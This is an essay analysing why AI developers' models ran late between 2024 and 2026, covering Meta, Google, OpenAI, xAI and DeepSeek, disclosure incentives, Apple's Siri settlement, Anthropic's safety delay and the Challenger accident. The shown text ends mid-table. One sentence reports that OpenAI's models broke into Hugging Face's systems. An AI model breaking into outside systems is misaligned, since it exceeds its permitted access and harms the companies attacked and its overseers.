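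Suppliers are growing quickly too. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion and Amazon Web Services' revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google had more demand for its data centres than it could meet, which would be unusual if companies were trapped in a contest they regretted.

However, Anthropic's computing costs rose again to 58% of revenue in the third quarter, and it made a small operating loss. Some of the cloud companies' growth comes from AI developers that they finance themselves, so sales to those developers are not independent evidence of demand from the wider economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also lost $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results, though the fall shows only that investors had expected more.

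Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to cover its largest computing contracts. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If computing costs stay at 58% of revenue, Anthropic will need about $178 billion of revenue a year. In the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was about $68 billion. At that quarter's growth rate of 45%, it would reach $178 billion in less than nine months. At 10% a quarter, it would take about two and a half years, which may still be soon enough because some of the capacity won't arrive until 2027 or later. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would owe more for computing each year than it took in.

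Weaker demand would also make it harder to stop work on individual models. The company would still owe rent on its chips, and if no customers were waiting to use them, finishing a doubtful model might be the best use left.

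## What AI companies did with models that ran late

When AI companies missed a target date for a model between 2024 and 2026, they usually dropped the model or released it under another name. Most of these companies then spent more on AI. The table covers seven such models and one late service, Meta's access for outside developers. It leaves out models that companies held back for safety reasons.

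| Project | First target | Later dates | Reported cause | What happened to it | Spending and leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | June 2025, then autumn or later | Too little improvement over earlier models | Meta finished training it but did not release it | $72bn of capital spending in 2025; new AI chief and new lab |
| Avocado (Meta) | Mid-March 2026 | May 2026 at the earliest | Weaker than rivals' models in internal tests | Came out on 8 April 2026 as Muse Spark | Up to $135bn planned for 2026; second AI engineering group |
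| Developer access to Muse Spark (Meta) | "Soon", in spring 2026 | Several postponements, then June 2026 | Unknown | Public preview on 9 July 2026 | As for Avocado |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | June 2026 | Still in testing in July | Weak coding; too little gain over a cheaper model | Google dropped it and announced Gemini 4 Argon | Capital spending rose; head of AI lab stepped aside |
| Orion (OpenAI) | Mid-2024 | December 2024, which OpenAI denied | Smaller gains than hoped | Came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 | Computing budget for 2026 roughly triple that of 2025 |
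| Claude 3.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 2024 | "At some point" | Unknown | Anthropic's next Opus was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 | Spending rose; same chief executive |
| Grok 5 (xAI) | End of 2025 | March 2026, end of 2026, early 2027 | Unknown | Unreleased in November 2026 | $20bn raised in January 2026; SpaceX bought xAI in February |
| R2 (DeepSeek) | Early May 2025 | Sooner than May, then no known date | Failed training on Huawei chips | Unreleased in August 2025 | Unknown |

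### Meta and Behemoth

Meta first planned to release Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 at its first AI conference for developers. It then moved its internal target to June, and later to autumn or beyond, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Babu (2025) summarised for Reuters in *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports*. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and employees doubted that it was enough of an advance to justify releasing it. Zuckerberg had publicly called it "the highest performing base model in the world", according to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*.

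Meta finished training Behemoth, but the model did poorly in internal tests. After the company announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025, the Behemoth teams stopped running new tests. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* quotes a New York Times report that in July, Alexandr Wang, the new chief AI officer, and other senior members of the lab discussed abandoning Behemoth. They wanted to develop a closed model instead, one that outsiders cannot download and modify.

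By then Meta had already paid for the training run. When students in Arkes and Blumer's airline experiment were in a similar position, most chose to finish their plane. Meta stopped, which is evidence against escalation on this model, but it stopped so late that it saved little of the model's cost. Its earlier decision about whether to continue the training run once the results began to disappoint would tell us more, but nobody has reported when Meta's leaders first saw those results.

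The forward-looking test probably also favoured stopping. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each piece of text it processed, so running it for customers would have been expensive. After the dispute over Llama 4's benchmark scores, another disappointing release could have damaged Meta's reputation. Some of the work may still have been useful, because Meta had said Behemoth would act as a "teacher" for its new models. A large model can do this even if the company never releases it, by producing examples for smaller models to learn from.

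Staw's work on responsibility suggests another possible explanation, that Wang found it easier to drop Behemoth because he had not chosen it. But the poor test results would have given any executive a reason to stop.

Meta expanded its wider AI programme after Behemoth failed. Senior executives blamed the team that had built the Llama 4 models, according to the Journal report as cited in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). The company paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, the data company that Wang ran, and hired him. It also offered researchers at rival companies typical packages of $200 million over four years, according to SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*. Two or three such packages would cost about as much as training Grok 4.

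### Avocado becomes Muse Spark

Meta's new lab finished pretraining its first language model, code-named Avocado, at the end of 2025. It started post-training in January 2026 and planned to release the model in mid-March. Meta then postponed the release to at least May, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. In internal tests, Avocado did better than Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year earlier, so it might have led the field in the spring of 2025. But it did worse than Gemini 3.0, which Google released in November 2025, before Avocado was finished.

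On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, which *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* (Abdullahi, 2026) identifies as the former Avocado. It came out about three and a half weeks after the first target and several weeks before the earliest date in the leak. The engineers may have solved their problems sooner than expected, or Meta may have released the model with some of them unsolved. Meta's own tests suggest that some remained. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Muse Spark scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta also acknowledged weaknesses in programming and in long autonomous tasks.

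One sign of escalation is a company changing its standard of success to suit bad results, and there is some evidence that Meta did this. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said that the new models would "push the frontier in the next year or so". In January 2026 he told investors that the first ones would be "good" but were mainly meant to show how fast Meta was improving. Pretraining had ended by then, so he may have lowered expectations because he had seen the results. But he lowered them before the team missed its date, and an honest executive who had learned more would also tell investors to expect less.

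Meta's leaders also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run the company's products. The public rarely learns which alternatives an AI company considered. With a licensed model, Meta could have kept its products competitive while it continued to improve Avocado, or lost less by cancelling it.

Developers had to wait longer than the public. Many businesses use AI through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. In April Meta offered API access only to selected partners, and Wang told other developers to expect it "soon". Nearly two months later, in June, Meta had postponed wider access several times and had no planned date, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. When the newspaper asked about the delay, Meta promised access that month, but it didn't open a public preview until 9 July, with an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1 (Weiss, 2026, *Meta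 releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). The model was already running in Meta's apps, so the delay probably had more to do with the service around it or with Meta's priorities, but no report gives the cause.

With Muse Spark, Meta also changed the order in which it builds models. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as "small and fast by design" and says that Meta confirms its method works on each generation before building a larger one. This resembles the $50 million test in the first section, in which a developer pays a little to learn whether a bigger expense is worthwhile. Meta also says its new methods need less than a tenth of the computing that Llama 4 Maverick needed for the same capabilities. If so, the company learned a great deal from its failure, but nobody outside Meta has confirmed the figure.

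### Google replaces Gemini 3.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, it wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that employees were already using the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro and that the company looked forward to "rolling it out next month". In late June, Google changed the training data to improve Pro's coding, but the results were disappointing, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*.

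Bloomberg reported in mid-July that Gemini Pro was months behind schedule, although Google's public deadline had passed only about two weeks earlier. Employees may have been measuring the delay from an earlier internal deadline. On 21 July, Google told Axios that Pro was in testing (*Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*, 2026).

*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites reporting that Google discarded several versions of Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Google released four versions of Flash between May and early September, so Pro had to surpass a better model each time. The latest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed about 74% of the runs in one programming test, the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5. It cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus 5. Customers would have had little reason to pay more for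 a Pro model that was only slightly better than Flash, so V, the value of success, was shrinking while Google worked on Pro.

Google also had other uses for the computers. It was short of computing capacity, and the amount of text its models processed for developers had grown by more than a third in one quarter. Changes to Flash needed less computing than changes to Pro, so several teams could test ideas at once. Because V was shrinking and A, the value of the best other use, was rising, Gemini 3.5 Pro is the clearest case here of a model that a company had good reason to stop developing. But outsiders don't know the remaining cost, or how long Google's executives continued after they had reason to give up.

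Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that on 30 September Google confirmed it no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro and announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 13 October, three and a half months after the end of June. Customers waiting for a flagship Gemini may see this as one long delay. It is not known whether Google trained Argon from scratch or built on the unfinished Pro.

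In the same period Google overhauled DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, the founder and chief executive, stepped aside, and several leaders of the Gemini work left the company. Reuters does not say that the late model caused these changes. At Meta the new leadership arrived before the company abandoned its model, but at Google it is unclear whether the leadership changes or the delay came first.

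On 18 November, about seven weeks after announcing Argon, Google replaced it in the Gemini app with a newer model called Neon, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). When models are replaced this quickly, one that is three months late may have missed most of the period in which it could have earned money.

### Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus

OpenAI released its late model, code-named Orion, even though it fell short of expectations. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had expected Orion around the middle of that year. At least two large training runs had produced less improvement than researchers hoped. Another report had given December as the release date, which OpenAI denied. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and it did so later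 that month.

Sam Altman said Orion would be OpenAI's last model without built-in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Orion's disappointing results therefore did not prevent OpenAI from moving to another method, though it might have moved sooner if it had used Orion's chips for reasoning research.

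Releasing GPT-4.5 may have been reasonable. OpenAI had already spent the training money, and it could learn from customers whether the model was useful. But the model was also expensive to run, and OpenAI would keep paying that cost for as long as it offered the model. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, within five months of its release, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price.

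Much less is on record about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus. The Decoder reported that Anthropic missed its 2024 date for the model. The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025. Anthropic may have abandoned 3.5 Opus and trained a new model, or continued the same work under a new name. As at Google, a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, had made the late one less valuable. Anthropic's spending kept growing, so losing or renaming one model did not shrink the programme.

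### Grok 5 and DeepSeek's R2

Elon Musk wrote in August 2025 that Grok 5 would come out before the end of that year and be "crushingly good". In November he told an investment conference that the target was the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large*. Grok 5 missed that date too. When SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, outsiders did not know when Grok 5 would arrive, according to Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*. The next target was the end of 2026, according to the vendor blog CometAPI, which is a weak source.

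On 10 November 2026, Musk predicted that within two or three months Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", Anthropic's September model. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* quotes the prediction, which implies a release in early 2027.

Musk's first three targets for releasing Grok 5 were each four and a half to five months away when he set them. This fits the planning fallacy, but the error is unusually large. If he had been as overoptimistic as the average thesis student, who took 64% longer than predicted, a release forecast for five months away would have taken about eight months, but Grok 5 was still unreleased fifteen months after his first promise.

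Missed dates are weak evidence of escalation, though. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and Musk planned two more intermediate models, Grok 4.6 and 4.7, with 1.5 trillion and 2.1 trillion parameters, according to Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch*. Grok 5 was rumoured to have six trillion. xAI could therefore sell smaller models and learn from them while customers waited for Grok 5. Its engineers also replaced much of the training software, which may have raised the cost of finishing Grok 5 but could make future models cheaper. The name "Grok 5" may also no longer refer to the model Musk promised in 2025.

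xAI raised money despite the missed dates. In January 2026, about a week after the first deadline passed, it announced that it had raised $20 billion and that Grok 5 was still in training, according to LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek planned to release R2, the successor to its reasoning model R1, in early May 2025. In February it wanted to bring the date forward, according to Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). But Chinese regulators had encouraged it to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, and it could not complete a successful training run on them even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which takes its account from the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty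 Huawei chips* (2025) gives the same cause for the delay, but both reports may rely on the same unnamed sources.

DeepSeek may have had little choice of chips. If refusing Huawei's would have lost it official support, then it had to try them to stay in business in China, and persisting for a while could make sense even with a low chance of success. If regulators only mildly encouraged it to use them, the company wasted months it could have used to train on Nvidia hardware. The reports do not say how strongly the regulators pressed.

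### One model or the whole programme

Of the seven models, only Grok 5 was still officially due for release under its original name in late 2026. Meta and Google stopped work on theirs after disappointing tests, and two other late models were released as Muse Spark and GPT-4.5. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies keep working on a model because they have already paid for it. They may have kept working on some of them for several months too long, but the leaks contain too little about the cost of finishing them to tell.

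Spending on the programmes, however, increased. Meta planned to raise its capital spending by up to 88% in 2026. Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic also raised their spending, and DeepSeek is the only company in the table with no available figures. Conditions at Meta resemble those in Staw's experiment. Zuckerberg had chosen to pursue frontier AI, had publicly committed himself to it, and gave the programme far more money after a bad result. He could replace the Llama team without questioning his decision to pursue frontier AI.

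But companies with successful models were also raising their capital spending. The 84% rise in combined capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was close to Meta's planned increase. If disappointment were driving Meta's spending, its increase would probably stand out more. The comparison is rough, because Meta is one of the four and its figure is the top of a planned range. It also doesn't rule out that all four companies are overspending.

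Rivalry can also lead a developer to drop an unfinished model and spend more on the next one, because a competitor's release can make the model obsolete and the developer more anxious to catch up. Avocado's results against successive versions of Gemini show how quickly a model can become obsolete. Meta recovered some ground, and by early September 2026 Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The programme was therefore not technically hopeless, although a better score does not show that Meta will earn back the money.

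The changes in method are consistent with reasonable learning. Meta began with a smaller model after Behemoth, and OpenAI moved from ever-larger conventional models to reasoning models. Google put more effort into Flash, where each experiment was cheaper. Switching methods after a few failures can be the right decision, as in the first section's example of an uncertain training method. The companies seem to have learned less about scheduling. Meta's new team missed its first release date and then repeatedly missed dates for developer access.

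Learning and rivalry explain these seven models better than escalation does. For the programmes, rivalry fits the evidence at least as well as escalation, but the two are hard to separate because both lead a company to spend more after falling behind. Separating them would require knowing what each company's leaders expected the programme to earn, and whether they would have approved the same plan if they had just joined and had no past decisions to defend.

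### What outsiders never see

The first target dates for Behemoth, Avocado, Orion and R2 all come from unnamed people. Employees are more likely to talk to reporters about a project in trouble, and reporters are more likely to write about one, so these cases cannot show how often AI models run late. The details can also be wrong or quickly go out of date, as Avocado's May date did.

The known cases may make AI companies look worse at stopping late projects than they are, because they leave out quiet cancellations. When reporters asked about Behemoth, a Meta spokesperson said, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically," according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and on models it never released, and some of those models may have been late projects that the company sensibly stopped.

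Other companies may be persisting with a doubtful model that has no public name or release date, and outsiders would not count it as late. Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth either. Without the leaks, outsiders would know only that Meta had announced a very large model in April 2025 and had not released it.

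## Why companies are slow to admit delays in public

A company that misses a private deadline, as Meta did with Behemoth, can choose whether to tell anyone. Its choice depends on what investors, customers and rivals would conclude from its silence, and on how much an admission would harm the company.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

In theory, a late company may gain nothing by keeping quiet. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose investors know that every AI company has set a release date, that each company's model is between zero and six months late, and that a company can prove what it reports. If no company reports its delay, investors assume an average of three months. Companies with shorter delays benefit from reporting them, so they do. The remaining companies are three to six months late, or 4.5 months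 on average, so those that are three or four months late now benefit from reporting too. The same reasoning then applies to a company that is five months late, until only companies that are six months late stay silent and investors can tell exactly how late they are.

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if investors don't know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose a company is worth $110 billion with a new model on schedule, $90 billion with a late one and $100 billion with no release planned. Investors think there is a 60% chance that it has no release planned, and a 20% chance of each of the others. A company on schedule announces the fact, so a silent company either has no plan or is late. Its average value is

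(0.6 × $100 billion + 0.2 × $90 billion) ÷ 0.8 = $97.5 billion

The late company therefore gains $7.5 billion by keeping quiet. If everyone knew it had set a date, they would infer from its silence that it was late, and it would be worth $90 billion whether or not it admitted the delay.

The risk of a leak makes silence less attractive, but perhaps not by much. If there is an even chance that an employee will tell a reporter about a delay, investors who have heard nothing will value a silent company at $98.6 billion. After a leak, the delayed company is worth $90 billion minus any penalty for hiding the delay. Silence is still the better choice unless that penalty exceeds $8.6 billion.

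This gives companies a reason not to name dates. When Amodei said Opus 3.5 would come "at some point", he gave outsiders no new deadline to check. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had named June for Gemini 3.5 Pro, so by July anyone could see it was late.

The theory also assumes that a company can prove good news. An AI company that claims to be on schedule cannot easily prove it before release, and late competitors can make the same claim. Investors should therefore give such claims less weight, which makes silence less suspicious.

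### What an admission costs

In 1983, the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that even a company with fairly good news may keep quiet if reporting it is expensive. Investors can't tell such a company from one with bad news, so they can no longer assume the worst when a company is silent.

Admitting a delay publicly may make it harder to recruit. Experienced AI researchers can choose between several employers, and a disappointing model may put them off. In May 2025, Quartz reported that 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the first Llama paper had left Meta, though it did not attribute their departures to the delays. Employees often know about a delay already, so a public admission mainly affects people the company hopes to hire.

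When a company admits that a model is delayed, customers who were waiting for it may sign with a competitor. But the admission can also increase sales of the current model, because people may postpone buying it if they expect a much better one next month. Investors may offer less money or ask for better terms, so a company that is about to raise funds has a particular reason to wait before admitting a delay. The effect on fundraising is not always large. For example, xAI raised $20 billion about a week after Grok 5 missed its first deadline.

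Admitting a delay may also encourage rivals to stay in the race. In the earlier war of attrition over a $100 billion prize, each company pays $50 billion a year and has a 0.5 chance per year of quitting. If one company admits a delay and its rival raises its estimate of that company's chance of quitting to 0.6, the rival's expected gain from staying is $60 billion a year, which exceeds the $50 billion cost. The rival will then stay until the other company quits.

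A company can also hope that the problem will disappear. If there is a fair chance that it will catch up, or that a competitor will announce a delay first, waiting another month may avoid all these consequences. This is similar to schedule chicken between teams, but it happens between companies.

The benefits of admitting a delay are less immediate. Customers can plan around a realistic date, and the company can explain the cause before a reporter does. Admitting the delay also reduces the risk that buyers will later claim the company misled them, as happened to Apple.

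### Apple's late Siri

In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple presented a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that was meant to use personal information to answer questions and to control apps. Apple launched the iPhone 16 that September and advertised these features on television, online and in print, according to The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m*. But the phones went on sale without them. In March 2025 Apple said that the new Siri would arrive "in the coming year", and it later withdrew the advertisements.

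A buyer, Peter Landsheft, sued Apple in federal court in California for false advertising and unfair competition, and the court combined his case with similar complaints. The plaintiffs alleged that the features did not exist when Apple advertised them and would not exist for at least two more years. The two sides agreed to settle in late 2025, and the agreement became public on 5 May 2026, when lawyers filed it with the court. Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting fault.

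The settlement covers about 37 million devices bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment*. Owners can receive $25 to $95 per device, depending partly on how many claim. If every owner claimed, the fund would provide less than $7 per device. Before lawyers' fees, it could pay the $25 minimum for at most 10 million devices, or 27% of the total.

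Some reports misidentified the plaintiffs. Nellis (2026), in *Apple Settles Lawsuit Over Late Siri AI Features For $250 Million*, called the case a shareholder lawsuit and wrote that the plaintiffs claimed harm to shareholders. But in a court filing quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, lawyers for iPhone buyers argued that their clients "would not have purchased the Eligible Devices or would have paid significantly less" if they had known the features were unavailable.

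The settlement still needed a judge's approval in May. The Next Web calls the 17 June hearing a final approval hearing, but it was probably for preliminary approval, which the buyers' lawyers had only just requested.

A pension fund filed a separate proposed class action for Apple's investors in the same court on 25 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Over App Sales Commissions, Siri AI Delay* (2025). The fund alleges that Apple inflated its share price by promoting AI features too early and by charging a legally risky 27% commission on purchases made outside its App Store. It says the shares fell several times as the truth came out. Apple asked the judge to dismiss the claims, and the motion was still pending in early May 2026. If the judge denies the motion, the investors' lawyers can demand internal messages showing what executives knew about Siri and when. By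 settling with the buyers, Apple avoided a trial that might have made such messages public.

Per covered device, the buyers' settlement is less than 1% of the iPhone 16's $799 starting price, so it may do little to deter a company of Apple's size. It also penalises a specific mistake, which is selling a product by advertising a feature that then arrives late. A developer that keeps its plans secret, or says only that a model will come "at some point", runs much less risk of such a lawsuit, even if its model is just as late.

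### Performance delays and safety delays

The public usually learns of delays caused by weak performance from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal relied on them for Behemoth, and ten current and former employees told Bloomberg about Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. When Reuters asked Google about Bloomberg's report, a spokesperson said the company was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government", but neither confirmed nor denied that weak coding had caused the delay. Because American officials had recently held up models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some readers might have concluded that Google was waiting for the government too.

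Some companies do admit delays in public. Apple announced its own delay, and Musk regularly names new dates for Grok 5. Both had already promised a date, so outsiders could see that they had missed it.

Companies often announce safety delays themselves. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had given no release date for the model, though several headlines called this a delayed release. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

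Announcing a safety delay can help with recruitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. A safety delay may also suggest to customers and investors that the next model will be very powerful, whereas a performance delay suggests the opposite.

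If every company with a disappointing model used safety as an excuse, such announcements would soon carry no information. They are more convincing when the company also gives something up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, says that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. With that many people involved, it would be hard to hide that an explanation was false, as the leaks at Meta and Google suggest.

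The contrast between the two kinds of delay may still be exaggerated. Nobody can count the safety delays that companies never mention and nobody leaks, so the share of safety delays that companies announce is unknown.

### What share prices can show

Investors seemed to react to the two kinds of delay in opposite ways. Meta's shares closed more than 2% lower the day the Behemoth report appeared in May 2025, according to Quartz. Alphabet's fell nearly 3% in July 2026 after the report on Gemini 3.5 Pro. Anthropic's rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

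The two falls are too small to prove much. If a share's annual volatility is 30%, which is fairly ordinary for a large technology company, the standard deviation of its daily movements is about 1.9% (30% ÷ √252 trading days). It would then rise or fall by 2% or more on roughly three days in ten, and by nearly 3% or more on about one day in eight. Estimating the effect of the news would require subtracting the wider market's movement and doing the same for many other delays. Reporters are also more likely to mention a share price when it seems to fit the story.

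Anthropic's rise was too large to be chance of that kind, but it had several possible causes. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds tracking an index have to buy the shares it contains. Anthropic had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its public offering, only about 5% of the company at its valuation of about $1.5 trillion. With so few shares available, these required purchases could have moved the price a good deal.

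MSCI had announced the change about ten days earlier, which gave other investors time to buy first. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had risen about 11% on the previous Friday, before the essay came out.

Other news may also have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but that unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. Mynavi News notes that the essay also described Anthropic using its model Claude to replace outside software with its own. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

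The size of the rise is a reason to doubt that investors were simply welcoming the delay. At the offering's valuation, a gain of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion to Anthropic's value. The company was earning about $68 billion a year, or less than $8 billion in six weeks. It is hard to see how starting one training run later could be worth more than 30 times that amount.

The blog Tech Trenches acknowledges the effect of the index but concludes that the market did not see the delay as a cost. That does not follow either, because investors may have thought the delay would cost Anthropic several billion dollars, and the other buying could have hidden their reaction.

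### What Anthropic told investors first

American companies do not have to report every setback to investors as it happens. Securities law mainly forbids false or misleading statements about things that matter to investors, and requires companies to disclose certain information at set times. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must describe its main risks in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over an important false statement or misleading omission in the prospectus without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic had no prospectus when Opus 3.5 ran late in 2024.

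Anthropic disclosed a delay in pretraining in the prospectus of its S-1, which it filed on 26 October 2026, five weeks before the essay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* places the disclosure in the risk factors section. The prospectus and the essay described the delay differently.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Amodei's essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
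| Reason | To protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft | To protect the weights and improve the model's alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to revenue and to Anthropic's position against rivals | A step towards slower, safer development |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Tech Trenches treats the two accounts as describing the same delay, and the dates and lengths are compatible. But the reports on the prospectus do not say which months the delay covered. Anthropic may have chosen a shorter delay in October, then extended it when adding work on alignment.

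Both descriptions can be accurate, because a later start may make the model safer and also reduce Anthropic's sales. Each document emphasised what mattered to its readers, and thezvi thinks the prospectus as a whole played down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue.

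Reporters found the disclosure on the day Anthropic filed it, although it was easy to overlook. Risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The essay reached a wider public, but investors who followed the news could have known about a delay for weeks by then. If the filing and the essay described the same delay, that is another reason not to credit the essay with the rise in the share price on 30 November.

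### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough to start pretraining. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Customers saw no interruption, and Anthropic released two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

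Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a reasonable argument, but the law deters companies from hiding a delay more than from inventing one. Investors can generally recover money only if a false statement led them to pay too much, and an invented delay, being bad news, would more likely have led them to pay too little. Inventing a delay still carries some risk, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, can act even when no investor has lost money.

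A better reason to believe the prospectus is that Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a delay. It was trying to sell shares, and it described the delay as a risk to buyers. The later essay is weaker evidence because Amodei used the delay to support his case for slower development. The law still forbids the head of a listed company from deceiving investors in an essay, but an investor who sued would generally have to prove he did so knowingly or recklessly.

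Outsiders can't check the reason from either document. Anthropic might have delayed the start of training for safety, or the run might not have been ready in November anyway. In the second case, a safety delay would have set the company back less than Amodei suggested, because part of the delay would have happened anyway.

People who saw dated planning documents could confirm the November target and check whether the data, code and chips for the run would have been ready by then. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Tech Trenches reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had researchers at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

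## How schedule pressure affected safety in other industries

Outsiders seldom see the documents that would show why an AI company changed its schedule. After a fatal accident, investigators can demand such documents and question people under oath, so there is better evidence on how delays affect safety from spacecraft, self-driving cars and medicines. Even in those industries, accident investigators can rarely show that a deadline caused a bad decision, because they rarely have comparable decisions made without a deadline.

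### Challenger and the flight rate

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, sealed each joint with two rubber rings called O-rings. On that cold morning, the rings in this joint failed to close the gap.

NASA won funding for the shuttle by promising routine, economical flights. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that even the nine flights of 1985 had strained the system. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or longer. For Challenger's last flight, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. Managers held the readiness review for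 Challenger's flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so they could not consider the O-ring damage that inspectors found on that shuttle's boosters four days later.

The commission questioned everyone involved in the launch decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day. The pressure came from NASA trying to fly more often than its staff and spare parts allowed.

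### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Engineers originally expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. The Rogers Commission documented how, over nine years, NASA and Thiokol came to regard O-ring damage as an acceptable risk.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened instead of closing | Kept the basic design, against the advice of some NASA engineers |
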